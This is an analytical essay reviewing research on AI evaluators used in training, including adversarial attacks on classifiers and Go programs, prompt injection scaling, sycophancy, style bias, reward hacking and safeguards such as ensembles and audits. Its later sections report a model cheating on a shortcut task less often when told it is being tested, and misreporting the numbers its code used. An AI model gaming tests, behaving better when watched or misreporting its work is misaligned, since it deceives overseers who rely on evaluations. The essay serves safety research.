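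The clearest measurement concerns adversarial training, in which developers alter examples to fool a model and then train it to handle them correctly. Canale reanalysed public data on spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to hold an attack's success rate to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). This was about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

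That is good news for defenders, but the exponent reflects the training method as much as the risk. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through five, which probably inflated the compute figures for small models and so lowered the exponent. Under a weaker form of adversarial training, no model reached the target.

Canale then corrected three faults in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models gave false answers, chose risky answers to questions about matters such as seeking power, and showed sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a view the user has just expressed. The table gives the exponents for all the models and for only those with at least 7 billion parameters.

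| Fault | All sizes | 7 billion and up |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.63 |
| Risky answers | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| Sycophancy, with two extra runs at 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Leaving out the small models raised every exponent, as expected from the proof, though the intervals for the larger models are wide. For sycophancy, the result is undetermined even with all sizes included. With the extra runs, the interval Canale used for classification is 0.52 to 1.15, so the burden could be growing more slowly than the models or slightly faster.

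The extra runs also show how easily one unlucky run can create a misleading trend. In the only run originally planned at 72 billion parameters, sycophancy took far more training to correct than in smaller models, which made it look as if the training needed was about to rise sharply. But both extra runs reached the target about as quickly as the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had.

Canale makes no claim about which exponents hold for current frontier models. This work also did not measure sensitivity to style. Sycophancy is the closest fault it measured, since an evaluator that defers to a claim about majority opinion makes a similar mistake, but the slope for sycophancy is weak evidence about the slope for sensitivity to style.

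### When attackers get more compute too

The exponent of 0.60 describes the resources needed to defend against an attack of fixed strength. The data come from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first posted in 2024), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack. They trained language models as classifiers and searched for short strings of text that would flip a verdict when added to the input. Two of their tasks used human preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, so those classifiers closely resemble reward models.

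Larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on the harmlessness task, but not obviously so on helpfulness.

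Adversarial training worked much better and brought attackers' success rate below 5% for models of all sizes. But at every size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. If the compute needed for an attack grew as the square root of the compute used for defence, a defender using 100 times more compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times more.

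Larger models did shift the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues say that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is also a projection, based on models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and it depends on the kind of attack. Larger models trained against attack strings at the end of the input kept most of their protection when the string moved slightly earlier, but no model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

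Later work gives some support to the defenders. Canale's reanalysis found the falling relative cost described above, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that robustness to prompt injection rose fairly steadily as an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. All of this evidence concerns deliberate attacks, so it bears on whether evaluators will resist manipulation but is little help in predicting whether they will stop preferring bullet points.

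### The case of superhuman Go programs

Go is a rare test of whether a system can be far better than people and still have a weakness that people can understand. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. This closely resembles training a policy against a fixed evaluator.

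The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the threat. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million steps before each move. Yet the adversary played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

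Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues describe a separate team at DeepMind that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the program played without search and in 65% when it used moderate search.

Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary, trained with just 6% as much compute as the program, beat it in 91% of games with a different trick. The researchers then alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won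 81% of games against it. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

More search made some of these attacks less effective, so the defences and extra computation gave some protection. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring attack, which a novice can learn to defend against. Training a new attacker against the finished version of an evaluator is therefore a much stronger test of its robustness than replaying attacks it has already seen.

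KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, as 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). A month later the former champion Ke Jie said in a live broadcast that deliberately chaotic, foolish-looking play can still defeat the best programs, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not a test, but it fits the earlier experiments.

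The Go results are relevant to the optimistic case because biased labels can't explain them. KataGo learned by playing itself, and the rules of Go determined who won. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing an identical opponent gave it little incentive to explore unusual positions. An evaluator trained on perfectly accurate labels could similarly misjudge kinds of answers that were rare in its training.

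The analogy with KataGo has limits. The attacks made it misjudge who was winning, which is more like accepting a manipulative wrong answer than preferring the tidier of two right ones. A Go program also can't look up an unfamiliar trick or ask another system for advice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, fairly presents the opposing view that capability often improves robustness. On this view, exploitable weaknesses may be a sign that today's systems are still incompetent in ways that truly intelligent ones won't be.

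The essay nevertheless gives only a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. Solving it here means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective guesses from 2023. FAR.AI researchers also worked on both Go studies and the classifier study, so the three aren't independent. This makes DeepMind's separate result more valuable.

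### Trends that reversed

Some tendencies get worse with model size before they get better. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times more compute than any in the contest. Averaged over ten tasks, performance fell with size at first and then rose.

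Wei and colleagues propose that such tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and only the largest do the task they were given.

Style could distract evaluators. Suppose an evaluator picks the more polished answer whenever it notices the polish and can't check the content. The invented figures below show how style's influence could then rise and later fall as evaluators become more capable.

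| Evaluator | Notices polish | Can check content | Swayed by polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Medium | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| Large | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The last column is the chance of noticing the polish multiplied by the chance of being unable to check the content. Someone who tested only the small and medium evaluators would conclude that the problem gets worse with size. In some studied cases, such as some of those with false comments in computer programs, larger evaluators were easier to mislead. Those cases might lie on the rising part of such a curve, but no one has tested enough sizes to know.

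Improving trends can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that as models grew, they first became better at resisting prompt injection and then became worse. It predicted that this weakness would probably keep growing with scale. Larger models are better at following instructions, which may include those an attacker has hidden in the text.

Two biases can move in opposite directions as models in the same family get larger. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model in Canale's experiment agreed with the user's view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, while the rate of false answers fell from 53% to 12%. Canale also cites a study of Qwen models that process images. From 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, their reliance on shortcuts in the wording of questions fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, but their sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Length, formatting and tone may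 likewise follow different trends, so we should be wary of projecting a single trend for "style".

### Judging answers from newer models

In practice, answers change as evaluators improve, but the projections so far have treated them as fixed. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when an evaluator judges answers from models newer than those it learned from.

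The researchers used competition-style maths problems with known answers. An older, weaker group of models solved about 25% of them on a single attempt, and a newer, stronger group solved about 45%. From each model's attempts, the researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. They then trained evaluators on pairs from one group and tested them on pairs from both, using three underlying models and three training methods.

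In all nine combinations, evaluators trained on the older answers were less accurate on the newer ones. Retraining them on newer answers improved their accuracy every time. Unfamiliarity seems to have caused much of the drop. Greater difficulty alone can't explain it, because evaluators trained on the newer answers judged those more accurately than the older ones.

Evaluators had less trouble with answers older than their training data than with newer ones. Those trained on newer answers lost little accuracy on older ones and sometimes outperformed evaluators trained on the older answers. Training on old and new answers in turn gave the most balanced results.

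These evaluators had 8 to 24 billion parameters and were fine-tuned to judge answers, so a leading general-purpose model with a good prompt might hold up better. Their errors were about which solution was correct, and the researchers did not measure the effect of style. But the results show that an evaluator's accuracy depends on whose answers it is judging. A style bias measured on today's answers could likewise grow or shrink when new models write differently, even if nobody changes the evaluator.

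Canale points out that if researchers use the same judge to count failures in models of increasing size, the judge may miss a growing share of the stronger models' failures, making the trend look better than it is. People who disagree about whether an evaluator's own ability or its lead over the model it judges matters more are partly disagreeing about how serious this problem is.

### When experts can no longer check

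Most tests of AI evaluators compare their verdicts with human verdicts. This works as long as the humans are more reliable than the evaluators. Suppose experts pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and consider three evaluators.

| Evaluator | Correct verdicts | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts, including their mistakes | 80% | 100% |
| Makes few mistakes, unrelated to the experts' | 95% | 77% |
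| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 80% |

The worst evaluator agrees with the experts most often. The second agrees with them 77% of the time, when both are right (0.95 × 0.80) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.20). Anyone who chose or trained evaluators by their agreement with experts would therefore end up with the one that copies the experts' mistakes.

If experts' mistakes come partly from favouring polished writing, a perfect evaluator will look biased against polish compared with them. Conversely, an evaluator may prefer long answers because it has detected that the extra steps prevent an error experts overlook, or simply because they are long. The verdicts alone would look the same in both cases.

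Asking the evaluator to explain its judgments helps only if people can follow the explanation and it gives the real reason. Giving the experts more time, better tools or colleagues to consult would raise their accuracy and postpone the problem, but it would not help with questions that are too hard for any of them.

### Tests that do not need a better judge

People can sometimes detect a mistake without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a general method for doing this with systems such as chess programs and forecasting models. The tester looks for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, the probability that something happens by 2030 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2029. A forecaster that breaks this rule has made an error, even if nobody can yet tell which forecast is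 wrong.

Edits that preserve content, which the flip rate also relies on, apply the same idea to evaluators. Mechanical edits, such as removing bold type and headings, suit very advanced material best, because if a model rewrites a research-level proof in a new tone, there may be nobody who can confirm that the argument is intact. An evaluator whose verdicts stay the same after these edits can still be wrong.

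Planted flaws deal with part of this problem. A tester who deliberately breaks one step of a correct proof knows where the error is, even if an expert who had not seen the change would struggle to find it. The tester can put the same flaw into plain and polished versions of the proof and compare how often the evaluator misses it in each. Canale recommends planted failures for checking whether evaluators keep up as models grow, but warns that they may be easier to find than natural ones.

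The most informative test may use questions that later events or experiments will answer, because then no expert has to decide which use of style is legitimate. Suppose an evaluator estimates the chance that each of many research proposals will succeed, and gives about 70% to 100 polished proposals and 100 plain ones. If 70 of the plain proposals succeed but only 55 of the polished ones do, the evaluator has given polish too much credit. If both groups succeed equally often, any weight it gave to polish was justified.

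With 100 proposals in each group, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 13 points, so detecting a smaller bias would require many more proposals. The test also can't cover everyday moral disputes. Research proposals can take years to succeed or fail, and developers will probably have replaced the evaluator by then. Testers could shorten the wait by using forecasts that resolve within weeks, or new mathematical claims that a proof checker can soon settle.

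## What does this imply for aligning AI through AI feedback?

AI feedback can be useful, but an evaluator can understand what people value and still be unsafe to train against. Its verdicts must also reflect that understanding and remain sound after the model being trained has adapted to them, and style can interfere with either. When researchers at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for good moral arguments, it became more decisive and consistent, but its moral judgement did not improve. Developers have several safeguards, but most are weakened because evaluators often share the same mistakes.

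### The proposal and its three claims

Human values are too complex to write down in full. Someone who asks a machine to get their mother out of a burning building wants her alive and unhurt, even if they don't say so. Language models have learned many of these unstated conditions from human writing, so the proposal is to have a model judge what is good and train other models on its judgements. Constitutional AI was an early version of this.

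To align AI through AI feedback, the evaluator must know what people value, apply that knowledge in its verdicts, and remain accurate when developers train a policy on those verdicts. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the next. An evaluator might explain why flattery is bad for people and still score a flattering answer higher. Or it might mark down every flattering answer in a test set, then miss a subtler kind that appears only after a thousand training steps.

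The claim about knowledge has the best support so far, since even small models listed most of the considerations that philosophers raise about moral dilemmas. Whether evaluators use such knowledge in their verdicts depends partly on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini could recognise harmful content but often needed a content-only rubric to act on it. The claim about training has the weakest support, because a small policy learned to mislead even evaluators that weren't used to train it.

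It is also unclear whether an AI evaluator should learn people's preferences or their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most did not define values and relied on preferences instead, which can reduce complex ideas to binary choices. Preferences and values can conflict over style. A person may choose the more confident of two answers but deny, when asked, that confidence should count. An evaluator trained to predict that choice learns the preference instead of the value. The review also warns that replacing human annotators with AI evaluators could remove ways for people to contest the values a model learns.

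### Do language models answer the complexity objection?

Barnett (2023) claims in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models have made part of the alignment problem easier than some researchers expected. The argument is aimed at people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which long warned about the complexity of human values. Barnett reads them as having described two hard problems: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and making an AI care about what that function measures.

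GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions, and people can read and use those answers, so Barnett considers it well on the way to solving the first problem. Giving such answers takes more than understanding human values, because an AI could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that anyone has solved the second problem.

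Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied in the discussion that it had never seemed hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. On this view, accurate prediction is straightforward in theory, and the difficulty lies in shaping what an AI wants. Developers must get a complicated target into the AI's preferences, and that complexity makes an already unreliable method more dangerous.

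Another participant compared asking GPT-4 what is good with dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. Both are easy to specify, but nobody thinks the call would solve alignment. Others objected that the person who answers would be slower than the AI and lack its context, whereas a built-in model could follow every decision. That advantage lasts only as long as the built-in model can keep up with the AI it evaluates.

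Early understanding may still help with the harder problem. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But if a model understands such concepts early, they are more likely to shape its motives as well. Vojta Kovarik, who also joined the discussion, thinks that current models do care about our preferences, and that the open question is whether they will still care under much stronger optimisation.

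Barnett seems right that language models have largely met the human-level standard for judging ordinary outcomes, and that is progress. But the standard itself is part of the style problem, because an evaluator that matches people's everyday judgements will also reproduce their bias towards polished answers. Settling the dispute over whether an AI cares about human values would also not tell us how reliable an evaluator's scores remain during training, because that depends on the evaluator as well as on the policy's motives.

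### Rewarding good moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether rewarding a model for arguing well would make it better at judging moral questions. They used Gemma-4 E4B, a small Google model they call 4B, as both policy and evaluator. A larger model extracted moral dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program then confirmed that each of the two duties in a dilemma could be fulfilled but that no action could fulfil both. The policy had to argue each of the remaining 156 dilemmas from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics.

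The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and then compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 judgements. It considered 15 aspects of argument quality before choosing an overall winner. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers turned the results into rewards, subtracted points from answers longer than the group average, and penalised drift from the original model.

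They also checked the evaluator on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowd workers had rated, and compared it with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Result on human-written arguments | 4B evaluator | 31B evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with no stable winner | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Agreement with people, when the winner was stable | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| The same, where people had only a weak preference | 55.0% | 57.1% |
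| The same, where people had a strong preference | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Order-dependent verdicts, where people had a weak preference | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Order-dependent verdicts, where people had a strong preference | 22.7% | 2.6% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that size mainly improves consistency, but this slightly understates the larger model's advantage, since it gave a stable verdict on many more pairs. Across all pairs, it gave a stable verdict that matched the human preference about 72% of the time (0.893 × 0.804), compared with 52% for the smaller model. But neither model did much better than chance when people had only a weak preference.

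Training made the policy better at some things and worse at others. The table compares it with the original model on three outside benchmarks.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dilemmas: verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice posts: reply is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Advice posts: model sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
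| Advice posts: model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables: model picks the right moral from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options affected the verdicts less than half as often as before. But moral sycophancy (here, the tendency to side with whoever tells the story) hardly changed, and the policy accepted users' framing more often. Its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). The policy had scored its own replies for framing and indirectness, so the larger model scored them again. Its scores gave different rates for these problems but confirmed both changes.

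The policy also learned a style. It used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, wrote shorter sentences, and gave fewer reasons introduced by "because" and fewer concessions introduced by "though". The reward favoured "must" and similar words more than any other feature the researchers measured. Half of the features that changed consistently were significantly associated with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction.

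Answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. The penalty compared each answer only with the other seven in its group, so it did not change if all eight grew by 200 words. A penalty based on a fixed length, or on the original model's answers, would have increased as the answers grew.

The reward therefore helped shape the style, but the experiment doesn't measure style sensitivity, because it didn't vary the style while keeping the arguments the same. The researchers suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts will accept the premises in the prompt, since that is the easiest way to reach one. They have not tested this explanation directly.

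Consistency was also easy to get without training. With four chosen examples in its prompt, the original model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the options were reordered, and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. Someone who checked only whether reordering changed the verdicts would have preferred this version, even though it challenged users' assumptions least.

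The evaluator also got worse during training. It was the same model as the policy, so each update changed both. On the human-written arguments, the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, although the model agreed with people as often as before on pairs where order didn't change its verdict. A separate evaluator would not have changed, but the researchers did not train a policy against one, so we can't tell whether the harm came from the model judging itself or from rewarding argument quality.

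The experiment has other considerable limits. The researchers trained only one size of policy and ran each version once, and no person rated the trained policy's arguments. The drop on the fables is modest, and accepting a user's framing is sometimes right. A fluke is less likely because two variations of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the policy's private reasoning, likewise made the policy more consistent without improving its judgement. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a sensible-looking proxy for moral judgement can change how a model argues without improving its conclusions, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable evaluator would do.

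### Why aiming for approval may be a mistake

Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to build an AI whose goal is to get high scores from an evaluator, however good the evaluator is. They compare a student who wants to learn the subject with one who wants only high marks. Both study hard at first, but as the second student gets cleverer, they start looking for anything that raises their marks, including the teacher's weaknesses.

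The statistical part of the argument is the optimiser's curse. The more plans an AI considers, the more its choice reflects the evaluator's errors. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution. The highest-scoring of ten plans will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a thousand plans, the figure is 3.2, and with a million it is 4.9.

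Going from ten plans to a million roughly triples the overrating, so an evaluator with errors less than a third as large would cancel the increase. More generally, an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the policy can't find and use its mistakes. This calculation fails if a rare input can make the evaluator give anything the maximum score. A capable policy would look for such inputs, and researchers have already found phrases that do this to current evaluators.

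Another reply is to improve the evaluator along with the policy, since checking a plan is usually easier than making one. Those who reject approval as a goal respond that this advantage disappears when the policy uses information about how the evaluator works to design a plan that misleads it. Optimists' examples of checking, such as verifying the solution to a puzzle, involve a fixed test that a wrong answer can't pass by being persuasive.

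Critics also argue that the alternative has a similar problem. Developers who try to make an AI care about the real goal would still need information about what is good, and they could make mistakes in using it. For example, someone who wants an AI to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds. The AI would then pursue the wrong goal just as effectively as another AI would pursue a flawed evaluator's approval. Defenders of the original argument answer that an AI with roughly the right values would try to avoid mistakes about those values, while an AI that wants approval benefits from the evaluator's mistakes. This difference is real, but it applies only if developers have got the values roughly right.

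The argument is about the finished AI's goals, so it doesn't rule out using evaluators in training. A policy trained on an evaluator's scores might come to aim for honesty instead of high scores. Style bias can do harm even if the policy doesn't aim for high scores or know that an evaluator exists. Giving the policy better goals would protect against deliberate manipulation much better than against a slow drift in style.

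### AI judgements at Anthropic

Anthropic combines several kinds of AI judgement, according to its recent documents, and uses its constitution at various stages of training. Claude ranks possible responses and writes conversations to which the constitution might apply, responses in line with the constitution's values, and material that helps models learn the constitution. Anthropic can use all of this to train later versions of Claude.

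Rankings are only one way a Claude model's taste in prose can reach its successors. If Claude also wrote the example responses used in training, later models could learn its habits from them even if the evaluator's rankings were free of style bias.

Anthropic also uses an AI judge in safety audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator that uses interpretability tools to study transcripts of the model's behaviour. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It gave 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts a score of at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema notes that the system card gives little or no indication of how much treating situations as tests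 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

These scores are AI judgements, so they depend on how well the judge interprets the evidence. But they point to a problem for any safeguard that relies on testing, because a policy that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

### Evaluators outside the training loop

The simplest safeguard is to check a policy with an evaluator whose scores are never used to train it. Training then doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting that evaluator's particular weaknesses. This protection is limited because evaluators share some weaknesses. For example, the policy that misled GPT-4.1 had not been trained against it.

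Developers can also lose this protection by accident. Suppose they save 20 versions of a policy and release the one that the outside evaluator scores highest. If all 20 are equally good and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution, the released version will on average be overrated by almost 1.9 standard deviations of those errors. Choosing by score turns the outside evaluator into a weak training signal. To get an unbiased estimate, developers would need another evaluator that had no part in the choice.

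Policies may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from one task, and the line is more explicit than the signs a model might notice in a real audit.

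In other tests, peralice initially thought an automatic grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model's code used different numbers from the ones it had reported, so the grader was right and the model's prose had misled the human reader. An outside check is more useful if it examines the work itself, for instance by running the code, instead of relying on the policy's description.

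Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that, in training generally, feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. In systems that also generate their own tasks, the policy, the evaluator and the task generator may adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stagnates.

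### Ensembles

Developers can average the scores of several evaluators, so that a policy can't succeed by exploiting one evaluator's quirks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain when this works. If J evaluators have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

When the evaluators' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), adding evaluators steadily reduces the error. When ρ is 0.5, four evaluators are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two. In tests with real evaluators, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent evaluators.

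Disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal errors its members share. Suppose three evaluators score an answer 7.4, 7.5 and 7.6. Its true quality may be about 7.5, or it may be 7.0 with each evaluator adding half a point for confident prose. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the panel's scores alone can distinguish these cases, so evaluators that agree closely may just share a weakness.

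They also tested five evaluators on elementary maths problems. A very small model, which solved only 3% of problems on a single attempt, wrote 32 solutions to each, and the evaluators chose one. On 120 test problems, averaging all five scores selected a correct solution 10% of the time. The best single evaluator did so 7.5% of the time, only three problems fewer, while perfect selection would have reached about 37%. The advantage is clearer across all possible panels, where five evaluators beat single ones by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average also overrated the selected solutions less. None of the more sophisticated ways of combining scores reliably beat the plain average.

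Finding the shared error requires an outside measure of quality, which may have errors of its own. For maths problems, the correct answer can serve as that measure. Open-ended prompts leave the most room for style to influence a verdict, and outside evaluators can disagree about which answers are better. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators on such prompts, from two model families not represented in the panel, and found a correlation of −0.21 between their rankings.

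### Repeated audits

As a policy improves, developers need to check whether its evaluators still work, but an obvious test can give misleading results. This test measures how well an evaluator's scores separate overall successes from failures among the policy's latest answers. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) examines the problem for evaluators that each check one requirement.

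Suppose a good answer must be accurate and free of flattery, and one evaluator checks only for flattery. Early in training, most bad answers contain flattery, so the evaluator separates them well from good ones. Later the policy stops producing flattery, and nearly all the remaining bad answers are bad because they are inaccurate. The evaluator correctly gives these the same score as good answers, but it looks useless in the audit. A perfect flattery checker gets an audit score (AUC) of 1 − q/2, where q is the share of bad answers that are free of flattery. Its score falls from 0.90 when q is 0.2 to 0.525 when q is 0.95, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

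Cieślak and Łubiński found this pattern on maths problems whose answers had to be correct and in a particular format. As training raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65%, the format checker's audit score fell from 0.92 to 0.51. But the checker could still identify badly formatted answers with 99.5% accuracy.

Acting on such an audit can do damage. In a test on short texts labelled by emotion, chosen to show the effect, the audit gave a worse checker the higher score, 0.681 against 0.442, because that checker had also learned about the other requirement. On their intended task, the worse checker scored 0.570 and the better one 0.679. On a benchmark of electrocardiograms, retraining a checker on the policy's latest outputs made it worse at detecting failures in other outputs, and violations of the constraints increased.

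The remedy is to test each evaluator on the failures it is supposed to catch, and to keep examples of those failures in its training data even when the current policy no longer produces them. For style, developers could keep a permanent collection of padded, flattering and overconfident answers. They would still need to examine the latest policy's answers, since an old collection can't contain a cue that the policy has only just started using. Similarly, in the Go experiments, programs that withstood old attacks still lost to new ones.

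### Limits on optimisation

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise by stopping training early, penalising drift more heavily or choosing among fewer answers. Afrin and Shihab show that when very large errors are rare enough, the amount by which an evaluator overrates the chosen answer grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers it chooses from. Cutting that number from 1,024 to 32 therefore lowers this upper limit by only 29%.

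Such a limit also has a drawback when true quality and the evaluator's errors are independent and both normally distributed. A wider search then raises both in the same proportion, so searching less gives up real quality without making the scores any more trustworthy. Limits are worthwhile when the errors grow faster than quality as answers become more unusual, as they did in the experiments where true quality rose and then fell.

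Developers can't tell from the evaluator's own scores when to stop, because the scores keep rising past the best stopping point. They need an outside measurement to find that point, so how well a limit works depends on how good the other safeguards are. Limiting one visible cue can also make another worse, as when a length penalty made a policy more confident.

### What each view of style implies for the safeguards

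Three groups would put their effort in different places: the optimists, the people who blame human data and preference training, and the people who expect capable policies to exploit any remaining weakness.

| Main view | Outside evaluator | Ensemble | Audits | Limits on optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability brings expert judgement | Use the most capable one available | Adds little if one member is much better than the rest | Concentrate on questions it can't check | Relax them as evaluators improve |
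| Human data and preference training teach the bias | Choose one that doesn't rely on the same kind of preferences | Choose members with different training data | Don't use ordinary preferences as the standard | They slow the drift but don't change its direction |
| Capable policies exploit what remains | Keep it out of both training and model selection | Helps only where weaknesses differ | Examine the trained policy and attack the evaluator afresh | Keep them strict until outside evidence supports more |

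The views conflict most over using a stronger evaluator from the same source as the training evaluator. An optimist would expect it to notice flaws the training evaluator missed. But if preference data caused the bias toward style, both evaluators could approve of the same polished answers, and their agreement would give developers false confidence. Changing only the style of the answers and checking whether the stronger evaluator's judgments change would help settle the disagreement.

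All three views support using evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose. Developers can get such evidence for much technical work but rarely for moral advice. A developer could reasonably use AI feedback to train a model to refuse requests for working malware, because people can check a sample of its responses. Training a model to give the moral advice that an evaluator rates most convincing is riskier, because a more persuasive style could raise the score without improving the advice, and developers may have no independent result to check the score against.
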